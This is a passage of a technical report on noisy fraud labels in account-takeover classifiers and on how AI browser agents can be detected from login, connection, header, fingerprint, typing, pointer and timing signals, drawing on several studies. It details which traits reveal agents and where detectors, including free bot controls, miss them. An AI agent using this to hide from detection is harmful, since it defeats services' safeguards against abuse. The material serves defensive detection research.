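Only 1,200 of the 2,198 positive labels (54.6%) are right. The negative labels include 800 takeovers, but there are so many negative labels that 99.9% of them are still right.

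The assumed flag coverage may be too high. *Identifying Linked Fraudulent Activities Using GraphConvolution Network* (Shrivastava and Pathan, 2021) describes an account takeover problem in which known fraud, mostly reported by owners, is less than 15% of all fraud. With α = 15%, the service would flag only 300 of the takeovers, and 23% of the positive labels would be correct.

#### Measuring a classifier against the flags

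Suppose a classifier raises 2,000 alarms, 1,000 for accounts that were taken over and 1,000 for accounts that were not. If its errors are independent of the service's errors, 600 of the true alarms and one of the false alarms are for flagged accounts.

| Measure | True value | Value measured against the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1,000 / 2,000 = 50% | 601 / 2,000 = 30% |
| Recall | 1,000 / 2,000 = 50% | 601 / 2,198 = 27% |
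| False positive rate | 1,000 / 998,000 = 0.10% | 1,399 / 997,802 = 0.14% |

Even a classifier that found all 2,000 takeovers with no false positives would have a measured precision of 60% and recall of 54.6%.

An engineer who knows α and β can recover the true precision by rearranging the noise formula:

true precision = (measured precision − β) / (α − β)

With these rates, the precision in the 2016 study's main result would rise from 18% to 30%. But nobody has published α or β for that service, and the correction holds only if the errors are independent.

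If the classifier and the service make the same mistakes, measured precision can be too high. Suppose a network rule has wrongly flagged the accounts behind 400 of the 1,000 false alarms in the example. Measured precision would then be 50%, which happens to match true precision. A classifier that reproduced the flag list exactly would have a measured precision of 100% and a true precision of 54.6%.

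#### What the 2016 scores imply

The AUC in the 2016 study limits how many of the flags can have been random mistakes. An innocent account flagged at random will outscore a typical unflagged account only half the time. If a share w of all flags are random mistakes, even a perfect classifier can reach a measured AUC of only about 1 − w/2, which is 0.77 in the example.

Halawa and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.922 in their strict experiment, so at most about 16% of the flags can have been mistakes that the forest could not predict. Flags as accurate as Facebook's automatic labels would satisfy that limit. But the limit does not apply to wrong flags that the forest could predict, such as those from a rule about networks. The high AUC could therefore mean either that most flags were right or that the forest could predict many of the wrong ones, and the published scores are compatible with both.

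### When error rates vary with the features

The noise formula also holds separately for each kind of account, with its own α and β. Comparisons between different kinds can then go wrong. Here are three invented groups:

| Accounts | Chance of takeover | α | β | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who seldom sign in, so few notice a thief | 4% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Owners who sign in daily from home | 2% | 60% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
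| Owners who use a network that a rule treats with suspicion | 1% | 60% | 5% | 5.6% |

A classifier trained on these flags would rank the groups in exactly the wrong order, and more flags of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that ranking. Changing the threshold would not help, because any threshold that includes the owners who rarely sign in also includes everyone else.

Some variation in α does less harm. If the service most often catches the takeovers that are easiest to recognise from login data, α rises with the chance of takeover, which helps the classifier rank likelier takeovers higher.

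*Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) argues that the chance of missing a fraud case depends on the company and on the companies connected to it, and that such harmful variation is common in fraud data. It calls the unlabeled cases "hidden fraud". The same could be true of a network of hijacked accounts, because investigators who find one account may then look at the others.

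The way researchers collect accounts can have the same effect. In *FISSION*, Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish (2026) warn that labels derived from collection rules may carry traces of the collection process, which would explain why some classifiers do well on one dataset and badly on another. In a Twitter dataset they used, the median human account had 864 recorded events and the median bot had 23. A classifier could do well on this dataset just by counting events, but it would be of little use against a very active bot.

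### Correcting for flag errors

Researchers have several ways of learning from unreliable labels. Few of the public tests concern takeovers, for which public data are scarce.

#### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proposed a method that treats unflagged accounts as unlabeled instead of negative. It assumes that every flag is right, so β = 0, and that all targets are equally likely to get one. The noise formula then becomes:

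P(flag | x) = α · P(target | x)

The engineer trains a classifier to predict flags and estimates α as its average score on flagged accounts that were not in the training data. If the features show with certainty that these accounts are targets, P(target | x) is 1 for each of them and the average score equals α. Dividing another account's score by α then gives its chance of being a target. With α = 60%, an account with a score of 0.3 has a 50% chance of being a target.

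The engineer can also retrain the classifier with each unflagged account counted as partly a target. An unflagged account with a score of 0.3 would count as 0.29 of a target and 0.71 of a non-target. The target share is less than half because the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the account is not a target.

False flags badly distort this method's estimates. In the example with 2,000 takeovers, a classifier that could separate the two classes perfectly would give the 1,200 correct flags a score of 0.6 and the 998 false ones a score of 0.001. The average score across all the flags is 0.33, so the engineer would conclude that the service had caught a third of all takeovers and that there were 6,700 takeovers instead of 2,000.

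Login counts also usually leave some doubt about whether an account is a real target, even for the highest-scoring accounts in the 2016 study. If real targets look much like other accounts, flagged accounts score well below α on average, even when every flag is correct.

Shrivastava and Pathan tried another approach to missed takeovers. They extended each known fraud label to accounts that shared an attribute, such as a device, with the labeled account, then used a graph neural network to search for other accounts that behaved similarly. Extending labels this way assumes that one criminal is behind the linked accounts, which is often false when the link is a family tablet or an office network.

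In their smaller test, the network found 10 of 11 hijacked accounts with three false alarms. In the larger one, its recall was 93% and its precision was 84%, compared with 72% and 62% for XGBoost. But both datasets were artificial, with 34 and 2,356 accounts, and the researchers had decided in advance which accounts were fraudulent. The tests do not show how often a label would spread to an innocent account at a real service.

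#### Correcting the loss

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust the loss for both missed and false labels. Let T be an account's loss if it is a target, and N its loss if it is not:

corrected loss with a flag = [(1 − β) × T − (1 − α) × N] / (α − β)

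corrected loss without a flag = [α × N − β × T] / (α − β)

A target has a flag with probability α and no flag with probability 1 − α. Averaging the two corrected losses with these weights gives exactly T, the loss the account would have had with the right label. For a non-target, the weights are β and 1 − β, and the average is N. The errors therefore cancel over many accounts, although the correction for any one account may be wrong.

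The method needs the values of α and β, and when targets are rare a small error in β matters a great deal. The noise formula gives the number of takeovers that an engineer would infer from the 2,198 flags in the example, if α is known to be 60%:

| Assumed β | Inferred takeovers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,663 |
| 0.05% | 2,832 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 2,000 |
| 0.15% | 1,166 |
| 0.20% | 331 |

When flag coverage is low, a few unusual flagged accounts can also distort the classifier, because each flag has a large effect on it. With α = 15%, the corrected loss for a flagged account is 6.7 × T − 5.7 × N.

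The correction also assumes that α and β are the same for all accounts. Some later methods let these rates vary with an account's features, but *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* argues that existing methods cannot fully handle hidden fraud, because the errors also depend on the account's neighbours.

#### Pruning suspect labels

An engineer can instead look for individual labels that seem wrong. One method is to split the accounts into groups and score each group with a classifier trained on the other groups. A flagged account with a very low score may have a false flag, and an unflagged account with a very high score may be a missed takeover. The engineer removes these accounts from training or sends them to a reviewer.

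Pruning works if wrong labels look out of place, as random mistakes usually do. Mistakes made by a rule often look normal. If a rule wrongly flags 5,000 accounts because they use the same network, those accounts will look like typical flagged accounts and receive high scores. A hijacked account that its owner reported may get a low score if it has only one odd login. Pruning would then keep the rule's mistakes and discard the real takeover.

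Benchmarks often add label errors at random. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), for example, reverses 20% of the labels in each class of a credit card fraud dataset. Doing the same to the example with 2,000 takeovers would produce 199,600 false flags and 1,600 correct ones, which is nothing like a real flag list. The paper also assumes that every label detected as wrong can be replaced with the right one, though it acknowledges that relabeling can introduce new errors in practice.

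*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses more realistic mistakes, from 19 datasets labeled by imperfect rules. These rules depend on the features and may conflict or assign no label. Pruning worked better after calibration, which adjusts a classifier's scores to match actual frequencies. However, the validation data had no label errors, and a service that has only flags would not have such data.

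#### Many cheap labels and a few careful ones

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification system uses cheap labels to learn which patterns might matter and careful labels to decide which accounts are abusive. Xu and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. A neural network takes more than 20,000 features of an account's connections and learns to predict millions of automatic labels for fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts. Its last hidden layer reduces the features to 32 numbers.
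2. A set of decision trees uses those 32 numbers to predict about 240,000 labels from human reviewers, half for abusive accounts and half for harmless ones.

The second stage needs far fewer labels than the first because it has 32 inputs instead of 20,000. The method assumes that the automatic labels, though often wrong, depend on roughly the same patterns as real abuse. If the rules never caught an inconspicuous kind of takeover, the 32 numbers might not preserve the information needed to find it, and training on the careful labels could not recover it.

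Xu and colleagues compared three models on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks:

| Model | Labels used in training | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account's own behaviour | Human | 0.81 | Precision never reached 95% |
| Neural network only | Automatic | 0.89 | 22% |
| Both stages | Automatic, then human | 0.90 | 50% |

Adding the second stage more than doubled recall at a fixed precision but hardly changed the AUC. Recall at a fixed precision depends only on how the model ranks accounts, so a change of threshold cannot explain the improvement. The automatic labels probably contained errors that varied with the features, though the change from a neural network to decision trees may also have helped.

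The test set had equal numbers of abusive and harmless accounts. If Xu and colleagues calculated precision directly from it, the same threshold would give a precision of only about 51% when 5.2% of accounts are abusive, which is their estimate for Facebook without the system. In live use, the system's precision stayed above 97%, so Facebook presumably set a stricter threshold. Xu and colleagues estimate that the system reduced the share of abusive accounts to 3.8%.

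Yang and colleagues first train on the accounts' own histories instead of the easily obtained labels. Their method cuts each history into two to ten consecutive pieces. A neural network learns to produce similar representations for pieces of the same history and different representations for pieces of different histories, without labels showing which accounts are abusive. A second classifier then needs only a small set of carefully made labels.

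One test of the method used Wikipedia sockpuppets, extra accounts that someone runs under other names, with labels from public investigations. When only 1% of the training accounts had labels, the method did more than 6% better than a classifier that used the original features. On the Twitter dataset, using 5% of the labels gave a result within 1% of the result with all of them. The method reached 98.7% accuracy on Wikipedia, but 96% of the accounts were not sockpuppets, so a classifier that flagged no accounts would have been 96% accurate.

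The method assumes that each account's history comes from one source. That fits a sockpuppet, but in a hijacked account the owner produced the earlier pieces of the history and the thief produced the later ones. Training the network to ignore the difference between them could remove the best evidence of a takeover.

#### A randomly sampled audit

The most direct way to learn α and β is to have people investigate randomly chosen accounts, whether or not they have a flag. Facebook's reviewers labeled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, which let Xu and colleagues estimate how much abuse all the company's systems had missed. They could not have estimated this from flagged accounts alone.

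The same sample would give a less precise estimate of α for a rarer problem. If 0.2% of accounts are hijacked, as in the example, 20,000 accounts would include about 40 takeovers, and the service would have flagged about 24 of them. The estimate would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A month of daily samples would reduce the margin to about 3 points but would require 600,000 reviews.

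The false-flag rate takes far fewer reviews to estimate, because the engineer can sample from the flags. In the example, reviewing 400 of the 2,198 flags would show that about 45% are wrong, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This puts β between 0.09% and 0.11%, which is accurate enough for the loss correction. To find missed takeovers with fewer reviews, the service can review a larger share of unflagged accounts with high scores than of those with low scores, then weight the results to match the whole population. It still has to review some accounts with low scores, because the classifier may miss the same takeovers the service missed.

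An audit depends on its reviewers being able to recognise a target. Facebook's reviewers see hundreds of signals for each account, but a thief who does little with a stolen account may leave few signs, and the service may have to ask the owner whether it was taken over. Reviewers should not know whether an account has been flagged, or they may simply confirm the flag. If they rely on the same network blacklist as the automatic rules, they will repeat the circular errors, and the audit will appear to confirm the flags.

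For some kinds of abuse, Facebook leaves a random sample of suspected accounts alone to see whether the predicted abuse happens, instead of relying on a reviewer's judgement. This produces better labels and shows how many alarms were right, but the abuse harms other users in the meantime. With suspected takeovers, the owner would also remain locked out or exposed during the wait.

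## What AI agents leave in login and session records

AI agents leave traces, but mostly in records that a login-only classifier doesn't receive. If AI-operated accounts look like all the others in the classifier's data, even perfect labels won't help it detect them.

### Where each signal appears

| Record | What it contains | When the service has it | Possible sign of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
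| Login telemetry | Time, result, network, location, browser name | At each sign-in or session renewal | A first sign-in from a data centre |
| Connection and request headers | How the browser sets up an encrypted connection, and the technical details it sends with each request | With the first few requests | No preferred language |
| Browser fingerprint | Screen size, fonts, processor cores and similar details that a script reads | Once the page has loaded | 13 processor cores and a single font |
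| In-page behaviour | Typing, scrolling, clicking and pointer movement | After seconds or minutes of use | A pointer that jumps straight to a button |
| Timing across days | Intervals between logins, posts or other events | After days or weeks | Activity at fixed intervals |

The 13 features in the 2016 study all came from the first row, except for the verified phone number. Research on detecting agents has focused on the three middle rows.

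Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and reply in a forum on a website the team had built. They ran each agent 1,000 times. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on seven test pages and compared them with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues collected 1,383 visits by six agents, older automation tools and the researchers themselves for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026).

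All three studies report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that makes no errors has an F1 of 1. The table gives the average over all the classes in each study.

| Signals | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 0.54 | Not tested | Not tested |
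| Connection set-up | 0.42 | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Request headers | Tested with the fingerprint | 0.79 | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 0.85 | Not tested |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.93 | Not tested | 0.82 |
| In-page behaviour | Not tested | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| All the signals in the study | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These classifiers had to identify the specific agent, which is harder than telling agents from people. When Wang and colleagues used only browser fingerprints, for example, their classifier often confused Claude's Chrome extension with OpenAI's Atlas browser and the open-source agent Browser Use, because all three had the same fingerprint on a Mac. A service that only needs to detect agents could ignore such mistakes.

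### Local and cloud agents at sign-in

An agent in the owner's browser uses the owner's cookies and internet address. Fayolle and colleagues found that the local agents in their study connected from the same network as the human participants, and that a reputation service classed none of the agents' addresses as belonging to a data centre.

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods and features it supports. A TLS fingerprint is derived from this list and reveals what software is connecting. In one comparison, the Claude extension had the same three TLS fingerprints as a person using the same version of Chrome.

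Cloud agents were much easier to recognise. ChatGPT Agent always connected through the infrastructure company Cloudflare, 88% of its visits came from data-centre addresses, and no other tool had its TLS fingerprint. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern instead sent their traffic out through home broadband connections in the United States. They appeared on 35 and 34 different networks, and only 1% to 2% of their addresses belonged to data centres.

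Agents also differ in whether they stay signed in between sessions. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern kept their cookies, while Browser Use started each session without them by default. An agent without saved cookies has to sign in for every task, and the site may treat its browser as a new device each time.

The next table shows how the Leeds account's invented week could look if the owner gave an agent five tasks, or if a thief got into the account.

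| Addition to the week | Successful logins | Locations | Networks | Browsers or apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| An agent in the owner's Chrome | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A cloud agent that stays signed in and uses one data centre | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A cloud agent that signs in for each task from a different home network | 9 | Up to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A thief who signs in once from another city | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

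The local agent adds nothing to these columns except, at most, session renewals that look like the owner's. The cloud agent in the third row has the same counts as the thief, and the one in the fourth row looks more suspicious than either. Fayolle and colleagues recorded visits to test sites, not logins to accounts, so these counts are inferred from how the agents connected and handled cookies.

A travel-speed check would also raise an alarm. If the owner signs in from Leeds and a cloud agent signs in from Frankfurt five minutes later, the 811 km between the cities implies a speed of about 9,700 km/h.

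A model that compares each login with the account's history would give a cloud agent's first login the highest risk score. If the owner kept using the same agent, its network and browser would become part of the history and the score would fall. But a thief who signed up for the same agent service could then log in from the same network and kind of browser with a stolen password.

A second-factor challenge can distinguish a thief from an owner signing in through OpenAI's cloud browser when the counts cannot, because a thief who has only the password cannot supply the code that the owner would enter. A correct code means that the owner probably took part in the sign-in, but it does not show whether a person or an agent will use the session afterwards.

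### What connections and headers identify

Many of the network signals that separate agents in a laboratory come from the machine or the browser, and would change if the agent ran somewhere else. Kang and colleagues found that the most useful TLS signal was the order in which the browser listed its encryption methods. Browser Use and Skyvern put a method called AES first, while the other four agents put ChaCha20 first. Chrome chooses the order based on whether the processor has AES hardware, so the difference probably came from the computers used in the test.

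The same company's agent can also look quite different in two studies.

| Agent | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | An extension in ordinary Chrome, with the same TLS fingerprints as a person | A computer-use model with a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window and announces this in its headers |
| ChatGPT | The classifier always recognised it from its TLS fingerprint | F1 of 0.46 from TLS, because its connections closely resembled those of Claude and Gemini |

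Kang and colleagues used a newer OpenAI model than Fayolle and colleagues, and perhaps a different browser set-up, so the second difference could have several causes. Either way, a classifier trained on ChatGPT traffic from one study could not rely on finding the same TLS fingerprint in the other.

Some headers were more revealing. Browsers usually send the user's preferred language, but almost all requests from AutoGen (Microsoft's agent framework), Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT left it out. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers contained combinations that a real browser would not produce, such as describing an image as embedded in a page but requested from outside any page. Skyvern's headers were the closest to a person's. Headers did not help distinguish Gemini from Claude and ChatGPT, and Gemini's F1 was zero for both headers and TLS.

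The classifier recognised the people in this study from TLS with an F1 of 0.97, but it may just have learned to recognise the researchers' laptop, which all 30 people used. When the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the machine and its software, the F1 for people fell to 0.84.

#### Agents that identify themselves

The header that identifies an agent most clearly is a cryptographic signature. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent adds two signature headers, so another program cannot easily impersonate it. Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Skyvern and Perplexity's Comet browser among the agents that do not sign.

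To test how much a common defence depends on this kind of cooperation, they turned on the two AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free service and asked each agent to do the three tasks. Six agents finished them. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it had identified itself. The controls also blocked some requests from the companies behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, but for Claude and Comet these came from the companies' servers rather than from the browser doing the task. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

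A signature would show that a session belongs to ChatGPT Agent, but a thief can give it instructions too. To detect a takeover, the service would still have to find out whether the person giving the instructions was the account's owner.

### In-page behaviour

When Wang and colleagues looked at how agents entered text, they found differences that no login record would contain.

| Agent | How it entered text | Average time between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
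|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted it with a keyboard shortcut | Not applicable | 67 ms for the shortcut keys |
| Atlas, Comet | Pasted it through software | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Claude extension | Filled the field directly, or typed if told to | Under 1 ms when typing | Under 1 ms when typing |
| Manus | Typed it | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed it | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
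| Skyvern | Typed up to 20 characters and filled in the rest | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |

The students took far longer between keys than the agents did, and their timing varied much more. They often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. Corrections were less helpful for telling students from agents. Manus pressed delete before filling in a field, and Skyvern typed some answers, deleted them and typed a variant, so both used the delete and backspace keys about as often as the students did.

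Pointer movement separated agents from people most clearly. A student's mouse left a continuous trail, while an agent's pointer appeared at the button at the moment of the click. Kang and colleagues report more than 150 pixels of mouse movement for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on one page, but this may not conflict, because they measured the total distance between recorded positions, which includes jumps from one button to another. They also saw ChatGPT press a separate key for each character, while Wang and colleagues saw it paste. As with TLS, agents that share a name such as "ChatGPT" may behave differently across versions and set-ups.

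These signals take time to collect. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier using only behaviour stopped improving after about three minutes, while one that also used the browser fingerprint stopped after about one minute. In the study by Kang and colleagues, headers and TLS were more useful at first, and all the signals together gave an F1 above 0.6 after three requests. Request timing reached an F1 of 0.85 over a full run but only about 0.3 after the first few requests. Even over a full run, its F1 for people was 0.54.

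A detection script that runs only on the sign-in page might miss an agent. If the owner types the password and then hands the session to the agent, the script records only the owner's typing. If the agent works in a browser that is already signed in, it never visits the sign-in page. To detect the agent in these cases, the script has to run on the pages where the agent works, such as the inbox or the payment form.

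#### Unfamiliar tasks

Near-perfect scores can depend on testing a classifier on the same tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained on two of their three tasks and tested on the third.

| Task kept for testing | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Behaviour became a much less reliable signal because the tasks required different actions. A classifier trained on agents searching a shop and writing a forum post has few examples of agents using date pickers and long forms. The fingerprint helped because it does not depend on the task, but each agent used the same few computers throughout.

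Kang and colleagues' perfect score may have a similar weakness. Their behaviour features included which test pages a visitor opened, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs. Another page had a button that appeared only under the pointer, and just AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Such behaviour helps identify agents on these seven pages, but a bank's website would not have the same pages.

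### The missing agent class

Many services already have software that sorts visitors into people and bots. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested how such software classifies an AI agent. They trained four classifiers on 5,000 sessions by people and bots, then ran them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a browser automation program.

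| Classifier | Agent sessions it classed as human |
|---|---|
| MLP, a simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a larger neural network for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

XGBoost found every agent, apparently because the sessions lacked scrolling and mouse movement. The researchers consider this a lucky coincidence that might not last.

They then trained classifiers to distinguish people, bots and agents. SAINT, a random forest and a classifier similar to XGBoost each identified all the agent sessions correctly in ten runs with different splits of the data. They did not repeat this test with the MLP, which had missed the most agents.

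Choudhary and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra class. But the new classifiers, unlike the old ones, were also trained on examples of agents. The researchers acknowledge that a two-class detector would have classified agents as bots if its training data had labeled them that way. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can fail on visitors unlike any in its training data. A separate class is useful because it lets the service treat agents differently from bots.

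A takeover classifier whose only classes are "hijacked" and "not hijacked" must put a delegated agent in one of them. "Not hijacked" is correct, but a cloud agent's logins may look more like a thief's than the owner's. A third class for delegated agents would let the service ask the owner about the agent instead of locking the account.

#### What the classifier recognised

When the researchers removed features one at a time, they could drop all four timing features without any loss in agent detection. They had designed these features to capture bursts of actions separated by pauses, a pattern they expected because an agent has to wait while its language model decides what to do.

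How often mouse movements were recorded and how much the length of clicks varied were two other features that, together, were enough to find every agent without mistaking anyone else for one. Playwright sends a click without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces, and its clicks all last about the same time. The classifier had learned to recognise the automation software, so it might also flag an ordinary script that used Playwright and miss an AI agent that controlled the browser in another way.

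A classifier using a single feature labeled every session as an agent, which gave it 100% recall but only 33% precision on a test with equal numbers of people, bots and agents.

The classifiers' perfect score may partly reflect how the training data were collected. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, who used the mouse but did not type or scroll, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and signed in. Choudhary and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to these differences, and the classifiers still identified every agent. But different software recorded the human and agent sessions, and the classifiers may still have been detecting that difference. The bot sessions were generated by drawing features from statistical distributions, though this matters less for the comparison between agents and people.

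### From the laboratory to real accounts

A classifier that makes no mistakes on a small test can still raise many false alarms at a large service. The best classifier of Wang and colleagues made no mistakes on a test set with about 109 human sessions. Each student did each task three times, so the sessions were not independent, but even if they had been, the 95% upper limit for the false positive rate would be 2.7%. At that rate, if agents ran 1% of a service's sessions and the classifier found all of them, only 27% of the sessions it flagged would be run by agents. Kang and colleagues had only 30 human runs, for which the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10%.

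The human participants were also too similar to one another. Undergraduates on their own computers do not represent customers who dictate text, navigate with a keyboard or use a screen reader. These customers may enter a whole sentence at once or click without moving a mouse, and a classifier trained without data from them could label them as agents. Fayolle and colleagues used themselves as the human group, on two Linux laptops.

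*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much the choice of computers can matter. The researchers re-analysed the headers and browser properties that Wang and colleagues had collected, but not the typing or mouse data. The seven agents had run on just seven devices. The researchers first split the data so that no browser configuration appeared in both the training and test sets, then split it again so that no device appeared in both.

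| Features | What was new in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All headers and browser properties | Browser configurations | 0.980 |
| All headers and browser properties | Whole devices | 0.618 |
| Browser properties only | Whole devices | 0.540 |
| Agreement between different properties | Whole devices | 0.774 |

The classifier did only a little better than guessing on new devices. Most of its earlier success had come from recognising the test computers. The performance of consistency checks fell less, perhaps because a contradiction between the data a browser sends to the server and the data a script reads from it does not depend on a particular computer. All three results for new devices are rough estimates because there were only seven devices.

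When an agent works in its owner's browser, the service receives the fingerprint of the owner's own computer, which differs from customer to customer. Wang and colleagues found that no agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but they warn against reading too much into this because the agents and students used different machines. If a student had installed the Claude extension, most of the student's fingerprint would presumably have stayed the same.

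The four studies also leave out sessions that an owner and an agent share. Averages over a shared session would mix the owner's slow typing with the agent's instant text. A classifier that scored each minute separately might detect the switch between them, but it would have less data for each decision. Agents built to imitate people would be harder to detect than the ones tested.

### Timing across days

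A local agent that logs in from an ordinary network and browser might still behave unusually. For example, if it works on a schedule, it could be active at regular times, day and night. The largest test of this idea comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

Many agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's computer and wakes the agent at intervals, called heartbeats. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that an agent left to itself will therefore post regularly, while a person who tells it to post will disturb the rhythm. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

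coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

The coefficient is 0 if every interval is the same. Li calculated it for 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times in two weeks.

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

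#### Why irregular posts may still be autonomous

Li assumed that agents wake every four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 1.3 million posts collected over 40 days, describes a default heartbeat of 30 minutes. Both could be right for different dates, because the platform changed its instructions to agents six times during those 40 days. An agent that followed such a change exactly would become less regular by Li's measure.

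The length of the heartbeat is not the main difficulty, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent checks its feed at each heartbeat and then may or may not post. Suppose it posts at a random share p of its heartbeats. The coefficient of variation is then:

√(1 − p)

If the agent posts at 10% of its heartbeats, the coefficient is 0.95, even though nobody has told it when to post. It would count as autonomous only if it posted at more than 75% of them.

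Interruptions raise the coefficient further. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours from 1 February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from that gap, would have a coefficient of about 1.1. Unless Li excluded the shutdown from the intervals, he would have classed this agent as influenced by a person. An owner who closes the laptop every night would have a similar effect.

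Regular posting does not prove autonomy either. A person can write a message and have a simple script post it every four hours.

#### The shutdown as a test

Li treats the shutdown as the main confirmation of his method. The platform had cancelled every agent's access credentials, and he argues that accounts under close human control would return first because their operators would notice and log them back in. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

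But he also says that agents on a heartbeat needed no manual set-up and resumed before the human operators did. He uses this to explain the high share of autonomous accounts, 47.9%, in the first few days after the restart. The two descriptions of the restart contradict each other. If an early return by either group counts as confirmation, the shutdown cannot be used to test the method.

Other evidence did not support the classification. Li found no significant association between regular posting and either promotional content or the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account. He concludes that these measures capture different aspects of human influence, but the timing measure might also just be a poor measure of it. Moltbook's records could not settle the question, since anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name and the platform did not record who had chosen the words.

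Timing provided stronger evidence about groups of accounts. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, almost all of them on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This pattern suggests that one operator, or at least a single program, was behind all four, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent or a simple script wrote the comments.

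#### What timing could add to a login classifier

An engineer could calculate the same coefficient from session renewals, or record the hours of the day when an account is active. Features that only count events discard this information. But Moltbook's timestamps come from posts, and an agent may post many times without signing in again, so a login record would contain far fewer events for estimating its rhythm.

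Ordinary software also connects on a schedule. The mail app on an account owner's phone might renew its session every hour, including at four in the morning. To detect an AI agent by its regular activity, a classifier would need to distinguish the agent's timing from that of the owner's mail, calendar and backup programs.

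## Why flags are poor labels for AI-operated accounts

Platforms flag accounts that they suspect of harm, such as spam, theft or deception. If an engineer uses these flags as labels to train a classifier for AI-operated accounts, the labels will be wrong for flagged accounts that people operate and for unflagged accounts that AI agents operate.

### Harm and operator

| | An AI agent operates the account | A person operates the account |
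|---|---|---|
| The account does harm | Hijacked account run by an agent; account created for an agent to send spam | Account run by a human fraudster |
| The account does no harm | Delegated agent; mailbox that a company created for its software assistant | Ordinary owner |

Platforms aim their flags at harmful accounts, and only some of those are operated by AI. Using the flags as labels for AI operation therefore mislabels a human fraudster as an AI, even when the flag correctly marks harm. It also makes an unflagged account run by a delegated agent a negative example, although an AI operates it.

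More accurate moderation would not make flags good labels for AI operation. If a service flagged every harmful account and no others, using its flags as labels would still mark every human fraudster as AI-operated and every harmless delegated agent as human. It would also remove the few correct labels that come from flagging such agents by mistake.

### An example with 50,000 agents

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and AI agents operate 50,000 of them. The top left cell of the table shows the abusive agents. All the figures are invented.

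| Accounts | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated agents | 49,000 | 0.1% | 49 |
| Abusive agents | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Human-run accounts | 950,000 | 0.2% | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 2,549 |

The service has flagged 649 of the 50,000 AI-operated accounts, or 1.3%. About 75% of flagged accounts are human-run, so an engineer who used flags as labels for AI operation would mislabel about three human-run accounts for every AI-operated account labeled correctly. Of the 649 flagged AI-operated accounts, 600 are run by abusive agents, so the classifier would learn very little about delegated agents.

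The service flags delegated agents half as often as people, so a classifier trained on flags would give accounts with their traits lower scores. If it learned the flag rates perfectly and could tell the three groups apart, it would rank abusive agents highest, people next and delegated agents last. A randomly chosen AI-operated account would then score higher than a randomly chosen human-run one only 2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

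This problem is not visible in the overall rates. The service flags 1.3% of AI-operated accounts and 0.2% of human-run ones. By the noise formula, that difference would be enough for a correct ranking if every AI-operated account were equally likely to be flagged, but the service flags a small group of them at a rate of 60% and the rest at 0.1%, which is below the rate for human-run accounts.

#### Which figures decide the result

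The next table changes one assumption at a time.

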